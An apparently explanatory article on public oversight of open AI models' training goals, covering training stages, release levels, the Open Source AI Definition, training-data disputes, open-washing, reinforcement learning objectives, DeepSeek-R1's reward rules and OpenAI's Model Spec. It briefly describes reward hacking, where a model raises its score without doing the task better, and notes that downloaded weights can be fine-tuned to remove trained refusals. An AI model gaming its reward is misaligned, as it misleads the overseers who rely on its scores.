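# Public oversight of training goals and documentation for open AI models

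## What is released with an AI model, and how its training proceeds

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers run a training process over an enormous body of text to set the values of billions of numbers, called the model's weights. These weights, rather than rules written by programmers, determine the model's output for any input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download and run the model.

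People often call a downloadable model "open source", though the download usually contains only the end product of training. The developer keeps the text the model learned from, the code that ran the training and the instructions about which answers to favour. Without these, an outsider who wants to know why a model refuses one request and grants another can do little except experiment on it. Public oversight of training goals aims to give regulators, researchers and citizens some say in what developers train their models to do, or at least a reliable account of it. The extent of that oversight depends on what materials and records remain after training, and on how much of that the developer releases.

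### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists six stages of development: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring it afterwards. The first three produce the model's weights. Few developers document all of these stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, does so for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to follow one model from start to finish.

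Training data starts as a pool of text from web crawls, academic papers, code and other sources. Developers remove duplicates, filter for quality and harmful content, and then decide how much of each source to include in the training mix. For Olmo 3, the cleaned pool contained 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the mix about 6 trillion. Some documents can appear in the mix several times. The Olmo team published the pool, the mix and the filtering code, so outsiders can see what text the developers had to choose from and what they trained the model on.

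Small choices in a filter can have large effects. The Swiss project Apertus, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the supercomputing centre CSCS, excludes web pages whose owners tell crawlers to stay away in a robots.txt file. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of applying this policy to MINT-1T, a public collection of web pages with images. Keeping only pages from sites whose preferences they had on file would have discarded about 96% of the collection. They instead removed only the sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2%. They also apply opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from earlier crawls if the owner opts out later. It would be very hard to tell from the finished weights alone which method the developers had used.

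In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the mix. After every batch, the training code adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering questions. Pretraining takes most of the time and hardware. The Olmo team spent 56 days on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and pretraining took about 47 of them, on up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). The team pretrained the model first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on another 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents.

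Besides the data, pretraining leaves behind code, configuration files, logs and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and a series of them lets researchers see when an ability or a habit first appeared. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announced five small models with a total of 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026), a research suite of language models, comes with 386 full training states and the order in which the models read their data, so that other researchers can resume a run from any released state. The code matters too, because it is the only exact record of some training goals. The Apertus code, for example, skips a random subset of tokens when it scores the model's predictions, which makes the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

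Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of prompts with good answers, written by people or other models. Many then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Hired workers mark the answers by following written labelling instructions, or another model marks them by following a rubric. The Apertus team released its preference pairs and the larger pool of scored answers it chose them from, and printed the rubric in its technical report.

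In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward function may be a second model that imitates human judgements, or a short program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. The artifacts from this stage are a set of prompts, the reward function and another set of weights. Reinforcement learning can change a model a good deal. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the team continued one run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, with the same dataset, and the model gained more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

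Each training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced, so a developer can publish a checkpoint after each one. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from six stages, which anyone can compare to find the stage at which a behaviour first appeared. Most developers who publish weights release far less, sometimes only the final weights and a model card, which is a short document about the model's uses, limits and test results.

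Companies then build software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, adds a chat interface, web access and content filters to OpenAI's models. Such filters are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads an open model can run it without them.

### The ladder of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts model releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table below uses the seven levels from Bengio and colleagues and adds Olmo 3 as the example of a fully open model. An API, in the third and fourth rows, lets a user's own software send requests to the developer's servers.

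| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Query the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Query it from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also train it further on new examples, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
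| Open-weight | Run it locally and fine-tune it independently | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also inspect the data and retrain, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of the above, for any purpose | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

A user who can only query a model sees its answers and has to trust the company not to change the model from week to week. Fine-tuning through an API gives the user a model adapted to a particular job, but the company still holds the weights and can refuse to do the fine-tuning.

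A user who downloads a model's weights has a fixed copy, can keep sensitive data on private machines, and can fine-tune the model for any purpose, including to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Licences often forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that these restrictions achieve much. They point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

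If the training data is also released, a user can trace a model's behaviour back to its cause. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Olmo's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and then tested targeted fixes.

Retraining is the most demanding option for the user, mainly because of its cost. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days of training for Olmo 3 Think cost $2.75 million, at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That covers roughly one run of the finished recipe and excludes most of the research that led to it. Developing a leading commercial model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Small models cost much less to train. The smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight GPUs, and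 the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on sixteen such machines. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090, and warns that a pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for a small research group to rerun. Intermediate training states reduce the cost somewhat, because a researcher can repeat only the part of training in question.

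The ladder is a simplification, because developers decide separately whether to publish each component. For this reason, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model and an account of its training methods, but did not publish the training data. A model released with its weights but no account of its methods would be on the same rung.

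Open-weight and open-source models differ in how much the developer releases. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may withhold everything else. An open-source model comes with its weights, its full training code and enough information about its data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent model, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. This is based on the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains why the distinction matters in practice: people can adjust a model with its weights, but they cannot fully investigate why it produces a given output without the code and either the data or a detailed account of it. A fully open model also includes the training data itself,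 as far as the law allows. Olmo, Apertus and Stanford University's Marin are fully open.

Such releases are more common among research models than among well-known ones, where they are very rare. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 entries from 17 model families and classes 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible. The auditors chose which entries to include, so the proportion probably does not hold for downloadable models in general. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for.

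The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, measured by how long ago a closed model had reached the same score. Fully open models still trail their open-weight peers, according to Xu and colleagues, who build one. So the downloadable models that people have most reason to use and oversee tend to come with less documentation than fully open ones.

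### Four tasks of public oversight

Overseeing a model's training goals involves deciding the goals, recording them, checking the record, and acting when it is false or missing.

Setting a model's training goals means choosing what it should imitate, what the reward function should favour and what the data should leave out. Developers mostly make these choices alone, and publishing the model afterwards does not change that. Smith and colleagues observe that even in open systems, the creators and other contributors keep control over the design, and therefore over the values that go into the training data and the later stages.

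Recording means writing those choices down where outsiders can read them, including cases where a rule did not work. The Apertus team keeps a public list of its datasets with their versions and licences. In it, the team notes that it could not apply page owners' opt-outs to some image datasets because those datasets no longer contain the addresses of the pages the images came from.

To check a record, an outsider has to compare it with something other than the developer's word, such as the data, the model's behaviour or a partial rerun of the training. How much the developer has released largely determines which of these comparisons is possible. Acting on the findings requires authority over the developer. A researcher who discovers that a published dataset does not match the model can announce it, but cannot order a correction or impose a fine.

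An arrangement can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, a developer can keep a complete and accurate record of goals that nobody outside the company helped choose, and a legislature can demand records that its regulator cannot check.

Anyone can run and alter an open model, so an accurate record of its original training may not describe the copy someone is using. The developer also cannot recall a faulty model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights still has a working model.

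## How open-source models are told apart from open-weight ones

Anyone can publish a model's weights and call the model open source, so people who want to hold developers to the term need an agreed test. The best-known test is the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, version 1.0, published in October 2024. The Initiative first proposed to finish it in 2025, but its partners objected that by then the term might have lost any clear meaning and European regulators might have written their own definition.

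### What the definition requires

The definition starts from the free software movement's four freedoms. People must be able to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without their changes.

Permission to modify something is of little use without the right materials. Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into a file that computers can run but people can hardly read. The definition of open-source software therefore requires the source code, in the "preferred form" in which a programmer would modify the program. For AI systems that learn from data, the Initiative decided that the preferred form consists of three components.

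- **Data information** is an account of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share: where the data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and state where to get it.
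- **Code** means the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, including the settings. The developer must release it under a licence that the Initiative has approved.
- **Parameters** are the weights and other configuration values. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints as something a developer might include, but does not insist on them.

The code requirement goes further than the one for software, which does not oblige a developer to release the compiler. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative explains that training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised. It also explains that the definition refers to approved "terms" for parameters, but approved "licences" for code, because lawyers do not yet know whether copyright covers weights. A developer may therefore not need a licence to free the weights, but must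 still state explicitly that everyone is free to use them.

Weights alone fail this test, even if the developer calls the release "open source weights". The definition applies the same requirements to models and to weights, so the data information and the code that produced the weights must come with them. Weights are easier to modify usefully than a compiled program, because people can fine-tune them, but some research needs the other components too. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which required the full dataset and the checkpoints.

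The most useful parts of the definition for oversight of training goals are the labelling procedures, which should show what the developer asked its workers to prefer, and the training code, which should include any reward function written as a program. However, the definition does not require developers to explain why they chose those goals or to publish a behaviour specification, a written statement of how the model should behave.

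The phrase "substantially equivalent" is also vague. The definition sets no benchmark that the rebuilt system must pass and no limit on how much it may differ from the original, and nobody has to attempt the rebuild. The Initiative acknowledges that even a system's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably. In practice, somebody has to read the developer's account and judge whether it would be enough to rebuild the system.

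### Licences that fail on their own

A developer can release every component of a model and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition because of the licence terms. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, has a "responsible AI" licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. The definition's first freedom covers use for any purpose, so even a well-meant restriction violates it. According to the Initiative, BLOOM would probably pass if its licence changed, as would the code model StarCoder2 and the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi.

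The restrictions in Meta's licence for its Llama models are more commercial. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Governments that exempt open-source AI from some rules do so because they expect it to help research and innovation. Jordan Maris, EU policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, argued that restrictions based on user numbers or commercial use undercut that reasoning, in a talk summarised in the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

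Some supporters of openness take a less strict view of licences. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller point out that developers release a substantial share of downloadable models under responsible AI licences. They think a model with such licence restrictions can still be meaningfully open, although it probably does not meet the original definition of open source.

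### Four models put through the test

The Open Source Initiative approves licences but does not certify models. In 2024 it asked volunteers to test drafts of the definition on 13 systems whose developers described them as open. The Initiative reports that most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Pythia, an early version of OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting, so there is no official list of open-source models.

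The table below applies the final text to four more recent models.

| Requirement | Olmo 3.1 32B Think (Ai2) | DeepSeek V4 | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Released, for both the base and the final model | Released | Released | Released |
| Terms that allow any use | Yes: Apache 2.0 | Yes: MIT | No: Meta's own licence | Yes: Apache 2.0 |
| Data information | Yes, and the datasets themselves | No: broad categories only | No: partial details | No: little or nothing |
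| Full training and data-processing code | Yes | None listed in the model card | No | No |
| Result | Open-source, and fully open | Open-weight | Open-weight | Open-weight |

Olmo easily qualifies as open-source rather than just open-weight. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to three datasets for the base model, the data for later training stages, and separate code repositories for pretraining and post-training. The weights are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

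DeepSeek V4 is released under the MIT licence, which is just as permissive. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) divides the pretraining data into public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies, but names no dataset in either category. For post-training, the card mentions question-and-answer pairs produced by the company's researchers, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed. It does not describe the instructions for writing or scoring those answers, so a reader cannot learn from it what DeepSeek trained the model to prefer. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes the release as open weights and notes that a separate technical paper gives more detail about the data.

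The other two models fail in different ways. A draft of the *Openness Index V1.0*, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on several aspects of openness, gives gpt-oss-120b its top mark for the licence and zero for disclosure of pretraining data. Llama 3.3 has a more restrictive licence but earns partial credit for data disclosure, a score meant for developers who disclose details such as source types and filtering methods. Tarkowski and Keller, however, wrote in 2024 that the Llama models came with no information about training data at all. On either view, Meta has not supplied the complete description and the lists that the definition requires.

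### The dispute over data

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, and this is its most disputed part. The decision goes back to a vote in February 2024, when about thirty volunteers split into four groups to study one system each: BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia and OpenCV, a software library for computer vision. They voted on which components a person would need to use, study, modify and share the system. They rated training code, model architecture and parameters "required", but training datasets only "maybe required".

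The Initiative then left datasets out of the next draft, drawing a line that it admits was arbitrary. It tested the draft and found that, even without a data requirement, the definition still admitted Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, and excluded Llama. Critics called the vote undemocratic and the selection of volunteers biased. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group, for instance, worked for Meta. The Initiative replied that it had meant the vote only as a signal of priorities, which people could then dispute in public. A vote by thirty volunteers is weak evidence of what developers in general need.

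Critics mainly argue that people cannot study a model properly without its training data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that if training data is not freely available to everyone, the result is not the same as open source. In *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a thread on the Initiative's own forum, one participant argued that developers select, filter and deduplicate data before they train on it, much as programmers edit source code before they compile it. The Initiative accepts that data is essential for studying a system, and study is one of the four freedoms, so the participant concluded that the definition must require the data. Many modifications, such as removing a source and training again, also have to start from the data.

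The Open Source Initiative disputes the comparison of training data with source code. Programmers write every line of the Linux kernel, and anyone can rebuild the same program from those lines. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, and a second training run on the same data may not produce the same model. The Initiative also says researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily use its original training data.

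Its other main argument is legal. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records, but not to let the hospital publish them. EU copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted text under certain conditions, but gives them no right to pass on copies. Maris adds that countries' rules differ even for old works, and that Italy, for example, restricts the use of images of Michelangelo's *David*. Felix Reda, a copyright expert and former member of the European Parliament, defended the same position in an interview for the Initiative, *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. The Initiative argues that if the definition required all the data, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while developers of closed models could train on everything else.

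To deal with these cases, the Initiative sorts training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What it is | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and pass it on | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it for as long as it stays online | State in full where to find it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | State in full where to get it |
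| Unshareable | The developer cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records | Describe it in detail |

The description of unshareable data should be good enough that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A developer could also leave out the unshareable data and retrain on the rest.

The legal argument is convincing for medical records but much less so for a company that keeps its data secret to protect a commercial advantage or avoid being sued. Tarkowski and Keller name both as reasons why developers disclose less than they used to. The Initiative asks for "explainable reasons" for withholding data, but it does not review models, so nobody checks the explanation.

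The Initiative's explanation of the definition also includes all legally shareable training data in the preferred form, while the definition requires only descriptions and lists. If a company pays workers to compare pairs of answers and owns the resulting dataset, the explanation apparently requires it to publish the dataset, but the definition seems to allow a description instead. This difference matters a good deal for oversight because those comparisons are some of the best evidence of what the company trained its model to prefer.

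Data information helps with recording a model's training goals, but much less with checking that record. An outsider who has only the developer's description of a dataset can look for contradictions in the description or test whether the model behaves as one would expect from it, but needs the dataset itself to count what it contains.

The prediction of a tiny niche looks partly too pessimistic, because Ai2 and the Apertus project have since published the training data for large models. The Olmo team described its 32-billion-parameter base model as the best of its size when it came out in late 2025. But these projects still face the copyright problem. Like nearly all open developers, they rely heavily on web pages that other people wrote, and publishing such a collection exposes a developer to a legal risk that a secretive competitor avoids. Pythia's developers faced the same problem with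 their dataset.

Tarkowski and Keller take a position between the two sides. They think the Initiative was right not to require open data, given how little of it there is, but that it should have kept the term "open source" for models released with open data and found another term for the rest. In their view, training datasets are the closest thing an AI system has to source code.

In FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, objects to a single definition of open-source AI. She argues that software, data and weights raise different legal questions and should each have their own definition, and says that OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" wherever it can. This approach also has problems, at least for data. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) reports that the open-source world still has no consensus on data licences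 or on who should decide about them.

In 2026, the Open Source Initiative reopened discussion of the definition's future with a series of small meetings it calls salons. It scheduled one in Raleigh, North Carolina, for 21 October and another in Barcelona for 27 October (Open Source Initiative, 2026). On 10 November, it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of the series. Version 1.0 of the definition remains current.

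The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2024 the volunteers voted under their initials in a public spreadsheet, and some companies complained that such an open and hurried process left them no time to agree on an official position. Private meetings may produce franker discussion, but they also make it harder for the public to find out who asked for any change the Initiative makes to the data rule.

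### Grading openness instead

A model either passes or fails the Initiative's test. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, defended this in 2025 by comparing it with software, where Linux and BSD have very different licences but both meet the same minimum standard. Others prefer to grade models by how open they are, and two of their schemes work quite differently.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, publishes the Model Openness Framework. It divides a release into components and sorts models into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

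- **Class III, Open Model**, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documents, including a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card (a short description of the data).
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- **Class I, Open Science**, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

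The components must also carry suitable open licences. Tarkowski and Keller think a tiered scheme is the easiest way to settle the dispute over data, because it can reward developers who publish their data and still include those who cannot. The Initiative's definition does not exactly match any one class. It requires the data-processing code, which the framework requires only in Class I, but not the datasets that Class I also includes.

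The European Open Source AI Index, run by a small team of academics and volunteers, grades each component of a model separately. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched it in February 2025 as the successor to their 2023 project *Opening Up ChatGPT*, which had grown into a table of more than 50 models. The index covers 14 components. Five concern availability: the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the finished model, and the training code. Six concern documentation, and three concern access, including the licence. The editors mark each component as open, partly open or closed, and combine the marks into an overall score.

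Treating the base model and the finished model separately helps when studying training goals. If a developer published the web pages used in pretraining but withheld the preference data from post-training, the stage that did most to shape the model's answers, the Index would show this. Its entry for Olmo links to both the pretraining mix and the reinforcement learning data.

Classifying models only as open source or not leaves out differences within each group. DeepSeek V4, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss all fail to qualify as open source, although businesses can use DeepSeek V4 and gpt-oss on much freer terms than Llama 3.3. The models that qualify also differ in an important way, because some have published training data and others have only a good description of it. The separate term "fully open" helps identify those with published data.

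An overall score has the opposite weakness, because a developer can make up for a missing component with good marks elsewhere. The Index counts a preprint, a published paper, a model card and a datasheet (a detailed description of a dataset) as separate components, so thorough paperwork can raise the score of a model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. Someone who wants to examine the preference data has to look at the individual marks to find out whether it is available, because the total does not show this.

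The framework's classes avoid this trade-off because a model must include every component a class requires to enter it. But they can hide useful disclosures. A developer that published all its training data but withheld its evaluation code would stay in Class III. The name of that class, "Open Model", could also mislead people who do not know that it requires neither training code nor data.

### Open-washing

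Open-washing means presenting a product as more open than it is. With AI models, this usually means calling an open-weight model "open source". Sometimes the product is even less open than that. The European Open Source AI Index criticised the Swiss company Proton over its assistant Lumo. Proton had not disclosed the model underlying Lumo, and the Index judged the assistant less open than the models of companies that are evasive only about their training data.

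Licences cause some of the confusion. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most used open models have a licence approved by the Initiative, but warns that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. DeepSeek's model card, for instance, correctly describes the MIT licence as open source, but then uses "open-source deployment" to mean running the downloaded model. The licence lets people do as they like with the files they receive, but does not oblige DeepSeek to release any others.

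OpenAI accurately describes its gpt-oss models as open-weight, although "oss" usually stands for open-source software.

Developers have good reasons to want the "open-source" label. It suggests that outsiders can inspect and improve a model, which attracts programmers and reassures customers. It can also have legal value because the EU's AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from certain duties, under its own test, which does not require them to publish their training data. Developers who disclose everything lose out if competitors can use the same label while disclosing much less, because customers then have less reason to choose the fully disclosed models. The public also loses if people take the label to mean that somebody has been able to check the model.

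The problem also affects models built on other models. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a survey of Hugging Face, found 20,069 models with the word "open" in their name or description, most of them based on larger models. A researcher who fine-tunes Llama can publish all the fine-tuning data and still be unable to say what Meta trained the original on. About 200 models account for nearly half of all Hugging Face downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative, so a few developers' decisions about disclosure affect a very large number of users.

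It is hard to tell how far the definition has reduced open-washing. The French company Mistral stopped calling its models "open source" and now uses "open weights", a change for which the European Open Source AI Index takes some credit, but Meta publicly rejected the definition. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force in 2025 that most AI companies do not accept the Initiative's authority, and that open-washing was still a problem a year after the definition came out. Brock blames the definition for some of the confusion, citing a Meta-sponsored report whose authors made up their own definition of open-source AI. The Initiative can refuse to approve a licence, but it cannot make a company stop using the term "open source".

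## How training goals are set, and what a record of them should contain

A developer can fully meet the Open Source AI Definition without explaining what it wanted its model to do. The training materials contain some of this information, but developers set training goals in many places, including datasets, instructions to labellers, code and written principles. Some choices exist only as a number in a configuration file.

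### Where goals enter

In pretraining the model learns to imitate text, so choosing the text is also choosing a goal. The text can also bring in influences the developer did not plan. DeepSeek pretrained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. The company reports in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper in favour of publicly funded AI, argues that developers make critical safety decisions during pretraining and settle many of them before releasing any weights.

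Supervised fine-tuning also works by imitation. Whoever writes or selects the example answers decides how long a good answer is, what tone it takes and which requests the model should refuse. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any such examples, on the theory that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the training did not reward readable text, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then started R1's post-training with thousands of examples in which the reasoning reads like a person thinking aloud.

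In preference training, much of the goal is in the labelling instructions. When a model does the labelling, those instructions are a prompt. DeepSeek published the prompt it used when its V3 model acted as the judge. The judge must write its own answer first, then decide which of two other answers is more helpful, relevant and concise. If the question is ambiguous, the judge should treat a request for clarification as the more helpful response. These are decisions about how an assistant should behave, and a user who wants a long answer straight away might have decided differently.

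In reinforcement learning, the reward function sets the goal, and an automated grader that follows a prompt like DeepSeek's can serve as that function. Some developers also write a behaviour specification, which affects the weights only after the developer turns it into examples, labelling instructions or rewards. This conversion can change the specification's meaning.

### What reinforcement learning maximises

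Developers use several reinforcement learning algorithms, but most of them pursue some version of this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. π is the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability.
- r(x, y) is the score that the reward function gives the answer.
- E means the average over the training prompts and the answers the model writes to them. The choice of prompts therefore matters too, since a reward for admitting ignorance does little if every prompt has an easy answer.
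- π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the model writes, and it is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.
- β is the price of moving away. A high β keeps the model close to the reference, while a low one lets it change a great deal to earn more reward.

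Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the divergence has reached 10. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward. With β at 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, the penalty is 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent changes but not the total change since the start. A record that gave β without this schedule would overstate how closely training kept the model to its starting point.

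The rewards often combine several aims. Imagine that a developer scores answers for correctness and for how much they please the user:

| | Correctness | Pleasing the user | Total, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

A scores higher with the first weighting, so training makes answers like it more common, but B scores higher with equal weighting. The two answers tie when correctness counts for two thirds of the total.

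The size of the effect depends on β. For the model that best satisfies the objective, the odds of writing A over B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e raised to the power of (reward of A − reward of B) / β. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the first weighting produces a model that writes A about 3.3 times as often as B, while equal weighting produces one that writes B about 4.5 times as often as A.

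No calculation can show how much weight training should give to correct answers over pleasing the user, because that depends on what the developer values. The chosen weighting is not recorded in the file of model weights. An outsider can test the finished model and notice that it tends to please people, but cannot work out the numbers used in training, because different numbers can lead to the same model. For example, a developer who doubled every reward and also doubled β, the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model, would get the same best model.

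### The reward rules published for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek keeps its training data private, but its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes five kinds of reward.

| Reward | How DeepSeek calculated it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases | Mathematics, code and logic |
| Format | A rule checks that the reasoning is between the required markers | Reasoning tasks and general questions |
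| Language consistency | The share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language | All tasks |
| Helpfulness | A reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers | The final summary only, on general questions |
| Safety | A reward model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe | The whole response, including the reasoning, on general questions |

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight. It did not use a trained reward model for these tasks because it had found that long training against such models leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. For the same reason, DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage.

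The language reward is a good example of a documented value choice. DeepSeek found that it made the model perform slightly worse, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. Someone who disagrees with that choice can see the tradeoff the company made.

The balance between helpfulness and safety is much harder to find. DeepSeek assigned each general question to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and scored the answer only with the matching reward model. The trade-off therefore depends on how many questions went into each dataset and on the scale of each score, not on a weighting in the formula.

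The other gap is the definition of "safe". DeepSeek writes that it labelled the responses according to "predefined safety guidelines", but its description of the reward model does not set them out, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether a refusal to discuss a political subject counted as safe. The supplement's taxonomy of the company's in-house safety benchmark offers some clues, but the criteria a developer uses to test a model may differ from the rules it used in training.

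### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the company wants models to work out what people are trying to achieve as well as follow their words.

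The values conflict, so the Spec contains a "chain of command" for deciding which instruction takes priority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Each rule has an authority level, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives two examples. A model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever the user says, because that is a hard rule. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should generally do so, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override.

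This makes the Model Spec much better than DeepSeek's paper as an account of intended behaviour. Someone who gets a strange answer from ChatGPT can look up whether OpenAI meant the model to answer that way. The Spec also has a changelog and dated versions, so people can compare the new text with earlier ones such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the red lines against severe harms had not changed, but that the rule about controlling an action's side effects had moved from the highest authority level to one that users can override. OpenAI had also removed instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI called this retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style.

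Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had written that its examples should expose hard conflicts and take a clear stance on them. Few people would object to any of the five values, so the useful information is in the order of priority and the hard examples.

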